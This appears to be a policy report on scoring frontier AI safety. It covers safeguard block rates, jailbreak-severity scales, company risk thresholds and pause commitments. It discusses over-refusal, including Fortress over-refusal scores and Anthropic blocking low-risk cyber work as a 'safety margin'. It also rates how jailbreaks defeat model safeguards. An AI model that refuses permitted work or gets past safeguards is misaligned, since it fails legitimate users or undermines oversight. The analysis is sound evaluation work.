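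Different units cause a similar problem. Averaging the jailbreak costs in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* with percentages requires first converting the costs to a scale from 0 to 100, here with Grok's $58 at 0 and $14,200 at 100. Gemini's $278 gets less than 2 if equal steps on the scale represent equal dollar amounts, but about 28 if they represent equal ratios.

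Even a single block rate for safeguards combines results for different kinds of requests, so it would depend heavily on their mix. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories. It aims to block everything in the most dangerous category, which includes writing ransomware, and expects for now to block high-risk work such as developing exploits. It also blocks much low-risk work, such as scanning public systems, as a "safety margin" that is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It intends to let through benign work, such as fixing known bugs.

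MLCommons subtracts a model's safety score under attack from its ordinary safety score and calls the difference the "Resilience Gap". All 39 models it tested had such a gap. The gap is useful to developers who want to know how much attacks lower a model's score, but a model that was already unsafe can have a small gap because its score cannot fall much further.

Some researchers would rather report capability and safeguards separately than combine them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI in 2025, argues that developers should report results from before and after they add safeguards. It measures capability and compliance with harmful requests separately and sets a threshold for each, at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, but stresses that both thresholds are arbitrary. Model A would exceed only the capability threshold, and model B only the compliance threshold. This is more informative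 than any single number in the table because it shows that A becomes dangerous if someone breaks its safeguards, and B if someone makes it more capable.

### Many tests on one scale

For capability alone, there is a better way to combine tests than choosing weights by hand. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from dozens of general benchmarks on one scale. The method, called item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

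$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A computer then finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results together. The slope acts much like a weight in an average. A benchmark on which strong and weak models score about the same gets a shallow slope and has little influence on any model's estimated capability.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and their difficulties are 140 and 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score about 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. If one model has taken only the easier benchmark and scored 73%, and another has taken only the harder one and scored 27%, the method gives both a capability of 150. Averaging each model's available results would put the first model far ahead.

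The index can be calculated even when some results are missing, and it can remain in use after any one benchmark becomes too easy. Once strong models score near the maximum on an old test, harder tests can replace it, provided that enough models have taken both. This is a fuller version of linking two tests through reference models. It uses many more models, so a chance error in one model's score matters much less. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

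Combining capability results into one number depends on those results moving together. A model that is better at mathematics is usually better at coding and science too, so one number per model predicts most of its scores fairly well. Safety results don't show the same pattern. Grok 4.7, for example, ranks high for resisting attacks and low for doing its work honestly, and a single safety number halfway between those results would predict neither.

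A good statistical fit could be even more misleading. In the Fortress results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score and the highest over-refusal score of the four models, while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score and the lowest over-refusal score. A statistical model could fit all four well on one scale, but that scale would run from permissive to strict. The data can show what a set of tests has in common, but someone still has to decide whether that common factor is safety. If the set includes honesty or reasoning tests, the common factor might be general capability.

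The equation also assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty for every model. That is roughly true of a maths exam, but when a developer blocks a particular set of attacks, they become very hard against its own product and stay easy against everyone else's. The fitting procedure treats such departures from the curve as noise, though they may be the most important results for safety. If a model refuses dangerous requests in every domain except one, a regulator needs to know about the exception. Missing results are also a problem, because a developer may have declined a test it expected to do badly on.

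The method therefore seems most promising for the capability part of a score for one risk. Several tests of virology, laboratory know-how and protocol design could plausibly share a scale. Checking this would require running many models on the same tests, but developers have so far shared few of their biology tests. Testers would also have to convert the result into something with a real zero, such as the chance of completing a stated task, before multiplying it by the share of requests that gets through, as in the table for models A and B. The original scale's zero is arbitrary, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than a score of 130.

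### Intervals and rankings

The scores for models A and B need margins of error too. If the capability test and the safeguard test had 200 items each, the 95% margins of error would be about 4 points for A's capability, 3 points for the share getting through its safeguards, and 7 points for each of B's figures.

The margin of error for a difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Using the averages, A is ahead of B by 7.5 points, give or take 5.4. Using the products, B is ahead of A by 11.5, give or take 4.7. Neither range includes zero, so both differences are statistically significant by the usual standard, even though they rank A and B in opposite orders. An interval shows how much sampling chance might have changed a score, but not whether the rule for combining the results was right. It also leaves out the effect of the harness,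 which can be much larger.

With 100 items per test instead of 200, the margin on the averaged gap would be 7.7 points, slightly more than the 7.5-point gap. Testers should then report A and B as tied under that rule. They would report ties more often if they published the interval for each difference. Without the interval, readers who see 47.5 and 40 will assume that the order is real.

Multiplied scores are especially imprecise for models with good safeguards. Model A's score of 4.5 has a margin of error of about 2.7, or 60% of its value, because only about ten of the 200 dangerous requests got through. The margin becomes a larger share of the score as safeguards improve. If one model let through 0.2% of dangerous requests and another 0.1%, testers would need to send each about 11,500 requests for the difference to exceed its margin of error. Few safeguard tests are that large, and repeating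 the same prompts wouldn't help much because a model's answers to one prompt resemble each other.

Long rankings are also likely to include differences that are due to chance. Ten models make 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally safe, about two pairs would differ by more than a 95% margin. Grouping models into tiers is usually more honest than numbering them from one to ten. Models with only a lower bound, like the top two in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, belong in the same tier.

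The designers of a standard could also recompute the score under every rule and weight they consider reasonable, and rank one model above another only if it scores higher every time. On Fortress, DeepSeek-R1 would then rank below o1 over a wide range of weights, while o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would tie.

### What happened with software flaws

Computer security has had an agreed severity score for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. A rater answers fixed questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account, and how badly an attack would damage the secrecy, integrity or availability of data. A public formula turns the answers into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as High, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as Critical.

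CVSS shows that an industry can adopt a common score. A bank and a hospital that run the same software can look up the same number, and neither has to employ someone who understands the flaw. CVSS is much less successful as a measure of risk, because the base score, which most people use, describes how bad a flaw could be but not whether anyone is likely to exploit it. Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so a team that fixes everything in order of CVSS score will spend a lot of time on flaws that nobody attacks.

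The formula can also miss what matters about a particular flaw. Heartbleed, discovered in 2014, let attackers read passwords and private keys from the memory of web servers. It scored just 5.0 under the version then in use, because the formula counted only a partial loss of secrecy. Raters also disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who use the system and found that they answered some of its questions inconsistently for common types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. A fixed questionnaire may therefore not be enough to make a safety score reproducible.

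Security specialists have built other systems to make up for these faults. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a number to lead an organisation to an action, such as fixing the flaw at once or waiting for the next routine update. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to CVSS, EPSS and SSVC for lessons about scoring jailbreaks. One plausible lesson is that severity, likelihood and urgency are separate, and that people will use a severity score to judge all three if it is the only number available.

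### Two scales for jailbreaks

Rating jailbreaks became urgent in June 2026, when what Resilient Cyber calls a "brief export-control-driven suspension" took Claude Fable 5 offline soon after its release. On 30 June, Anthropic announced the model's return and proposed an industry framework for rating jailbreak severity. It published an early draft in the first days of July. Anthropic argued that developers and governments couldn't discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms because they had no agreed way to describe severity. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) also presented the draft as a tool for discussions between companies and governments.

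Researchers who report jailbreaks have a related complaint. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* says that laboratories listen to reports but contest their severity, set the timetable for fixes on their own, and don't guarantee that they will act. The paper draws on co-author Gleave's experience as head of FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers. A shared scale would at least give researchers and laboratories the same questions to argue about.

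The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. It is open for comment until 21 December, and Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on it before then. Kumari's *Explained* says it will be tested on different jailbreaks as the Forum refines it. Both scales cover only hacking and use almost the same four axes. The endpoints given below for each axis are from the Forum's version.

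| Forum's axis | Anthropic's name for it | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | Attacks about as capable as with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | A skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
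| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | Needs very heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

These axes correspond roughly to the terms of the misuse formula at the start of the report. Capability gain is a judgement of uplift. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery affect how many attackers try and how many get past the safeguards. The harm from a successful attack has no separate axis, although Anthropic's top rating for capability gain also requires severe consequences.

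Anthropic considers skill in hacking under capability gain and skill in using language models under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak scores higher on capability gain if it speeds up experts than if it only helps novices. It scores lower if much of the output is wrong and the attacker needs expert judgement to pick out the good parts. A jailbreak could be very useful to a professional hacker and still need an expert in prompting to make it work.

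Both scales add the ratings. In Anthropic's draft, the total determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. On a scale like this, adding can work more like multiplying, unlike the addition that went wrong for model A. If each extra point on any axis made a jailbreak three times as dangerous, a rise of two points would make it nine times as dangerous, whether both points came from one axis or one came from each of two. But Anthropic describes its scale only as "logarithmic in spirit", and neither organisation has shown that a point on one axis is worth the same as a point on another.

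Adding the scores also causes a problem when capability gain is zero. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities could still earn points on the other three axes, whereas multiplying would give it a total of zero. Anthropic avoids this by assigning CJS-0 whenever capability gain is zero, regardless of the other scores. A zero on another axis doesn't have this effect, which seems right, because a jailbreak that took months to find is still dangerous in the hands of the person who found it.

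In the Forum's version, two ratings give a severity score, the other two give a likelihood score, and the sum of the two scores gives a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain also acts as a floor and a ceiling. Two hypothetical jailbreaks show why this might be necessary. The first gets 1 for capability gain and 3 on every other axis, a total of 10. The second gets 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope, 2 for deployment and 1 for discovery, a total of 8. If the ratings were only added, a well-known trick that barely improves on existing tools would outrank one that gives an attacker nearly everything the model can do. A ceiling set by capability gain can correct this, but it makes the other axes matter less.

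Both ends of the Forum's capability axis can also apply to the same jailbreak. For example, a model might be no better at hacking than free tools, even with its safeguards off. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard would unlock the model's full capability, which suggests a 3, but would give the attacker nothing new, which suggests a 0. The Forum presumably intends the 0, since it defines the whole scale relative to what attackers could already do, but raters could easily disagree.

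Anthropic's draft lets raters override the calculated level, but only to raise it. They might do so if a single output is alarming enough to demand a response, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. They might also raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others that are still open. The one-way rule is a sensible protection against a developer playing down its own problem. But the override makes the final level harder to reproduce, because two raters who agree on all four axes may still disagree about whether to use it. A standard could publish both the calculated and final levels, with the reason for any difference.

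A bigger problem for a safety score is that both scales rate individual jailbreaks rather than models. CVSS likewise scores one flaw at a time and gives no total for a product. Turning jailbreak ratings into a model score would take another rule for combining them. The best candidate is probably to use the rating of the most severe jailbreak that still works, since an attacker needs only one. But a model that nobody has attacked would then get a perfect score, so the score would have to come with a record of how hard people had looked for jailbreaks.

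### When the baseline moves

Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j, became public in December 2021 and had the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. Anthropic uses it to show how a jailbreak's rating on the jailbreak scale depends on when it happens. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and the model finds the flaw when no other tool or model can, so the jailbreak is rated severe. In the third case, a jailbroken present-day model finds the same flaw. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0.

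The model does the same thing in all three cases, and only the baseline (the tools an attacker could use instead) has changed. This is the right way to count when deciding which jailbreak to fix first, because a fix prevents very little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak for knocking a website offline, which attackers can already pay a black-market service to do.

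A moving baseline is much less suitable for tracking danger over time. Suppose existing tools let an attacker complete 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and a jailbroken model raises this to 70%, a gain of 40 percentage points. Two years later, a free model with no safeguards also completes 70%, so the gain from the same jailbreak is zero. A chart of jailbreak ratings would show a steep improvement in safety, even though every attacker could now complete more than twice as many of the tasks.

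The baseline also makes one developer's rating depend on another developer's safeguards. Models with weaker safeguards count among the alternatives, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 is rated less severe if an attacker could get the same help from a model that is easier to jailbreak. Each developer could then cite the others' models as a reason to rate its own jailbreaks as minor, and all of them would be correct under the scale's rules. Anthropic already applies similar reasoning to what Fable 5 blocks. The classifiers are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and to be more permissive about the rest. As other models improve, Fable 5 could block a smaller share of requests even if Anthropic's policy stayed the same.

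The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published before either scale was proposed, called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that common practice across companies might help. Neither scale can be reproducible until raters agree on which tools count as available, since two people with different lists will give the same jailbreak different ratings. Each rating should carry a date and the list of tools and models behind it. Raters could also keep one old list unchanged and score every jailbreak against both that list and the current one. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell today would then get a severe rating against a 2021 list and zero against the current one.

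## Thresholds that give a score its meaning

An agreed list of tools would make jailbreak ratings easier to reproduce. But even with a reliable rating, or a reliable score for a whole model, a regulator couldn't act until someone had decided how high is too high. That decision depends partly on how much harm people will accept, which no test of a model can measure.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for a biological attack, 1% of them get the help they need past its safeguards, and this help raises each one's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. With these invented numbers, the model adds 0.01 successful attacks a year, or about one a century. Two readers could accept all of these numbers and still disagree about whether to release the model, because one finds the risk intolerable and the other accepts it for the sake of faster work on vaccines.

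Once someone has chosen a limit, it implies a requirement for the safeguards. If *L* is the number of added attacks per year that people will tolerate, *N* the number of attackers and *u* the rise in each one's chance of success, then the share *b* who get past the safeguards has to satisfy

$$b \le \frac{L}{N u}$$

With a limit of one added attack in a thousand years, *b* can be no higher than 0.1%, a tenth of the share in the example. For a later model that helped attackers ten times as much, *b* could be no higher than 0.01%, so a safeguard score that is good enough for one model can be far too weak for its successor.

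Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend this kind of pairing in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, drawing on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call the limit a risk tolerance and want developers to state it as both a probability and a severity. So far, AI developers have mostly described their thresholds in words.

### The thresholds in force

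OpenAI applied wording from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Actor assumed | Harm assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: OpenAI, High | Give meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Novice with a basic relevant technical background | More likely and more frequent terror attacks |
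| Biology: Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone make or obtain such weapons and deploy them | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Biology: OpenAI, Critical | Enable the development of a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a regulated or novel one without human intervention | Expert in the first case, the model with laboratory tools in the second | Possibly millions of deaths |
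| Biology: Anthropic, CB-2 | Substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse |
| Cyber: OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Attackers who want to scale up existing methods | Many more attacks, with defenders falling behind |
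| Cyber: OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or run novel attacks from a high-level goal | A lone actor, or the model itself | Catastrophe through military, industrial or OpenAI systems |
| Cyber: Anthropic | No threshold in the policy | None | None |
| Both: Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | The minimum needed for a foreseeable path to severe harm | Depends on the path | Severe harm |

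OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biology thresholds are similar enough that merging them would take little more than rewording. Both assume someone with basic training and a known kind of weapon. One difference is that OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic gives no baseline date for this threshold.

The two companies' higher thresholds differ more than they seem to. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a novel threat, while Anthropic's CB-2 covers a model that lets a team do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model that gave such a specialist the last help she needed, but couldn't replace her, could be Critical at OpenAI and below CB-2 at Anthropic. A model that ran laboratory equipment and made a known, regulated agent by itself could also be classified this way, because Anthropic's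 threshold covers only novel weapons. Anthropic compares the team's prospects with what they would be in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Using a fixed date avoids the moving baseline of the jailbreak scales, but the two companies would have to agree on the date.

OpenAI and Anthropic also set different minimums for harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's higher threshold refers to events on the scale of a pandemic, and its lower threshold gives no figure for the amount of harm.

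Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities each one requires. It groups biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, whereas OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate research list in 2025. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant, before it reaches a critical level. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

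Cyber is harder to compare because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it. The policy's four thresholds cover the two kinds of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic restricts what Claude Fable 5 will do for hackers, but no capability level in the policy triggers those restrictions. A regulator who wanted to know whether Fable is also "Critical" would have nothing to look up. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which wants a public registry of AI capabilities, complains that Critical is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI".

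The companies also differ in the evidence they use. OpenAI decides in advance which results on its automated tests would indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. It can add "deep dives", including expert red-teaming and laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its most accurate tests changed so often. It now says it can't give highly specific detail beforehand about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) combines early-warning tests with a broad assessment and an explicit decision about whether the risk is acceptable. None of these companies decides on test scores alone, so two testers could agree on every score and still reach different verdicts.

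### Where recent models were placed

Astra's Critical designation shows how much judgement is involved. OpenAI ran Astra on ExploitBench, in which a model writes exploits for known flaws, and it scored 100%. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, used far fewer tokens, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, starting from an ordinary account, took full control of a hardened operating system.

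This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability. But the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and to flaws of all severity levels, and a browser and an operating system are not obviously many. Another company could have rated the model only High on the same results. OpenAI's reading was cautious, and probably right given the harm an error could cause.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 framework's High cyber threshold as "pretty vague" and its Critical one as "extremely high". Astra reached the Critical threshold less than a year and a half after OpenAI published it.

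Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, the same rating it gave Claude Mythos 5.1. Helping a science graduate with a known weapon is far from replacing one of the world's leading specialists, yet every model between those two levels gets the same rating. Models could become much more useful to attackers over several releases without any change in their rating.

The higher threshold has also changed. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. Anthropic last revised it in May 2026, and it now describes a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. A model that was below this threshold in early 2026 may therefore have passed a different test from Opus 5.5.

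### When testers cannot rule a danger out

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had capabilities at the Critical level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September. During the 25 days when it was unclear whether Astra had crossed the threshold, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release.

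Any score with a margin of error can leave testers unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If the threshold is 60 and a model scores 54, testers can rule this out with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 8, even though the model is the same. A standard has to specify what happens in such cases. Counting "cannot rule out" as a pass rewards developers for using small, imprecise tests, while counting it as a fail gives them a reason to pay for better ones.

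The second rule seems clearly preferable, but it needs a limit, because testers can never rule out a danger completely. Let *p* be the probability that a model is over the threshold, *M* the cost of missing a dangerous model, and *F* the cost of restricting a harmless one. Restricting the model is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold for acting is a probability of 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. A company and a regulator could agree that the probability is 5% and reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how much worse a miss is.

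The verdict also makes a pass-or-fail score harder to interpret. OpenAI describes a model from February 2026 as the first it "treated as High" for cyber. Treating a model as High leads to the same kind of safeguards as finding that it is High, which is sensible. But a reader comparing developers then can't distinguish a model that has shown a dangerous ability from one whose developer couldn't rule it out. A published score should report unresolved cases separately, with the reason. As models improve, dangerous abilities will get harder to rule out, and a pass-or-fail score may soon give every frontier model the same result.

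### Twelve frameworks and their missing limits

Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. In the March 2026 version of their assessment, scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice found among the twelve for each criterion would score 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
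|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 28% |

The last row matters most for a safety score because it covers how a developer decides what risk is acceptable and ties its measurements to that decision. Developers could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, but not their risk analysis, where even the twelve companies' best practices combined reach only 28%.

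All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's framework gives figures for deaths and damage, but a limit also needs a probability, and the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Without a probability, nobody can work out how small *b* has to be.

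These grades measure what companies commit to on paper, and their practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published new versions of their written commitments since March.

Numerical limits depend on uncertain estimates. If the estimates of *N* and *u* could each be wrong by a factor of ten, their product, and therefore the requirement for the safeguards, could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A developer could meet the limit on paper by choosing convenient estimates. The limit would still be useful because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening visible. People could see a change from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, whereas a company can quietly reinterpret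 a word like "acceptable".

### Absolute limits, relative limits and pauses

A limit can be absolute, meaning a fixed amount of risk that no model may exceed, or relative, meaning a cap on how much a model adds to the risk from models already available. Suppose an open-weight model with no safeguards already gives attackers some kind of help. A second model that offers the same help adds very little risk, so it passes a relative limit even if it fails an absolute one. As with jailbreak ratings, blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere protects hardly anyone, but if every developer reasons this way, the total risk stays high.

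If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements on three conditions: the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. But if every company adopted this policy, the others could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully".

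Anthropic commits to analysing the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admitting when that risk is significant even if its own models add little to it. If a relative argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

Anthropic's promises to pause also take competitors into account. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

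Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Both promises apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research, so a model could reach CB-2 without triggering either promise. Anthropic plans to extend its protections to more uses when a model reaches CB-2, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

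OpenAI's 2025 commitment is stricter as written. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

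By then, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra as Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. That judgement may well have been correct, but the 2025 framework has no Critical standard that an outsider could check it against.

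OpenAI has since shown that it will hold a model back. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example and says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats these as an aspiration, because new abilities make it hard to argue about AI models as rigorously. Anthropic has moved in the same direction by asking for strong arguments about future models instead of listing the controls they will need.

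A safety case can take account of evidence that no score includes, but safety cases are much harder to compare than scores. Anthropic warns that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. These differences and the new pause commitments make it harder to set a shared threshold. Under those commitments, the same score could stop a developer that is ahead but not one that is behind, or stop a company one year but not the next because its rivals have caught up.

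### Safeguard levels matched to attackers

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* offers the most developed proposal for a shared line on the safeguard side. It makes seven recommendations:

- The first two are about comparability. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report in a standard form how easily someone can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs once someone has.
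- The third asks for a separate judgement for each major deployment configuration.
- The fourth and fifth deal with change. Developers would specify how safeguards have to strengthen as uplift grows within a capability tier, and report how they reassess them after new findings.
- The last two protect legitimate science, through trusted access for vetted researchers and extra oversight wherever that access loosens a model's restrictions.

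Requiring stronger safeguards as capability rises within a tier would help with the wide gap between CB-1 and CB-2. Opus 5.5 and a model just short of replacing a leading specialist would still get the same capability grade, but the second would need better safeguards. This applies the relation between *u* and *b* in the formula above without requiring exact values for either.

GovAI also sketches how results could combine into "safeguard levels" that would show whether a deployment is adequate against particular threat actors. In an invented example, level 1 might hold against a novice who tries for a day, level 2 against an experienced jailbreaker who works for a month, and level 3 against a well-funded team that keeps going for a year. A rule could then require level 2 for a public model at CB-1 and level 3 at CB-2. A version of the model for vetted scientists might reach level 2 with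 looser filters, because identity checks and monitoring would provide some of the protection.

Levels like these have a real advantage over an index that averages test results. Each level's definition includes the attacker, so readers don't have to guess what mix of novices and governments is implicit in the index's weights. The levels would also be a fair test for open-weight models, though those models would probably fail the higher ones.

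These levels would be hard to measure. GovAI points out that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards at the level of the model, and don't address all the access controls and monitoring around it. A tester can count how many jailbreaks get through a filter in a week, but it is much harder to test whether a company would notice a patient attacker in month eight and ban the account. Until someone can test that, level 3 would depend largely on the developer's description of its own monitoring. The levels also wouldn't specify which one is enough for a given model, so someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

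### One line or several

Developers have a conflict of interest when they set their own thresholds, and some say they want a common standard. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI also complained of pausing training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough.

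The practical proposals are less convincing so far. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants common standards to cap how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and to require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set capability level. OpenAI favours measuring capability with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other evaluations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity on general text would also be a poor guide to biological misuse, because a model could get better at predicting novels and legal contracts without learning anything about pathogens.

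The best argument for letting each developer set its own thresholds is that nobody has got them right yet. In July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research, which it admitted had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company can fix a bad definition in weeks, while an international body might need years. If governments had agreed in 2024 to act when a model matched the average expert on a virology test, every leading model would now have passed that threshold, and the rule would not distinguish between them.

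States also have reasons to set different limits. A country with a large biotechnology industry loses more from strict limits, and one with good disease surveillance may be able to tolerate more risk. But an engineered pathogen would spread across borders, so purely national limits let one state risk its neighbours' lives. That is a strong reason for a common minimum standard in biology, even if states remain free to be stricter.

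It would help to separate the definition of a level from the decision about what to do at that level. Laboratories rate fire doors by how many minutes they hold back a fire, and building codes specify which doors need which rating. Similarly, developers and governments could agree on the actor, the harm, the baseline date, the evidence and how to treat unresolved cases, then argue separately about which deployments to allow. This would show whether two governments disagree about how much harm is acceptable or have merely measured different things, though it wouldn't settle such a disagreement.

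The lower biology threshold is the natural place to start because OpenAI and Anthropic already almost agree on it. They would have to choose whether the higher one describes a model that helps an expert or one that replaces an expert. A shared cyber threshold would have to wait until Anthropic wrote its own or someone else wrote one for it.

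## Checking a score against harm outside the test

A shared threshold is useful only if the score behind it measures the right thing. A biology score could be perfectly reproducible but measure general ability instead of virology. It could also measure virology well and still not predict what people can do in a laboratory. Checks on a safety score should therefore show that it tracks the stated risk rather than general ability, and that it predicts what happens outside the test.

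### Separating risk from general ability

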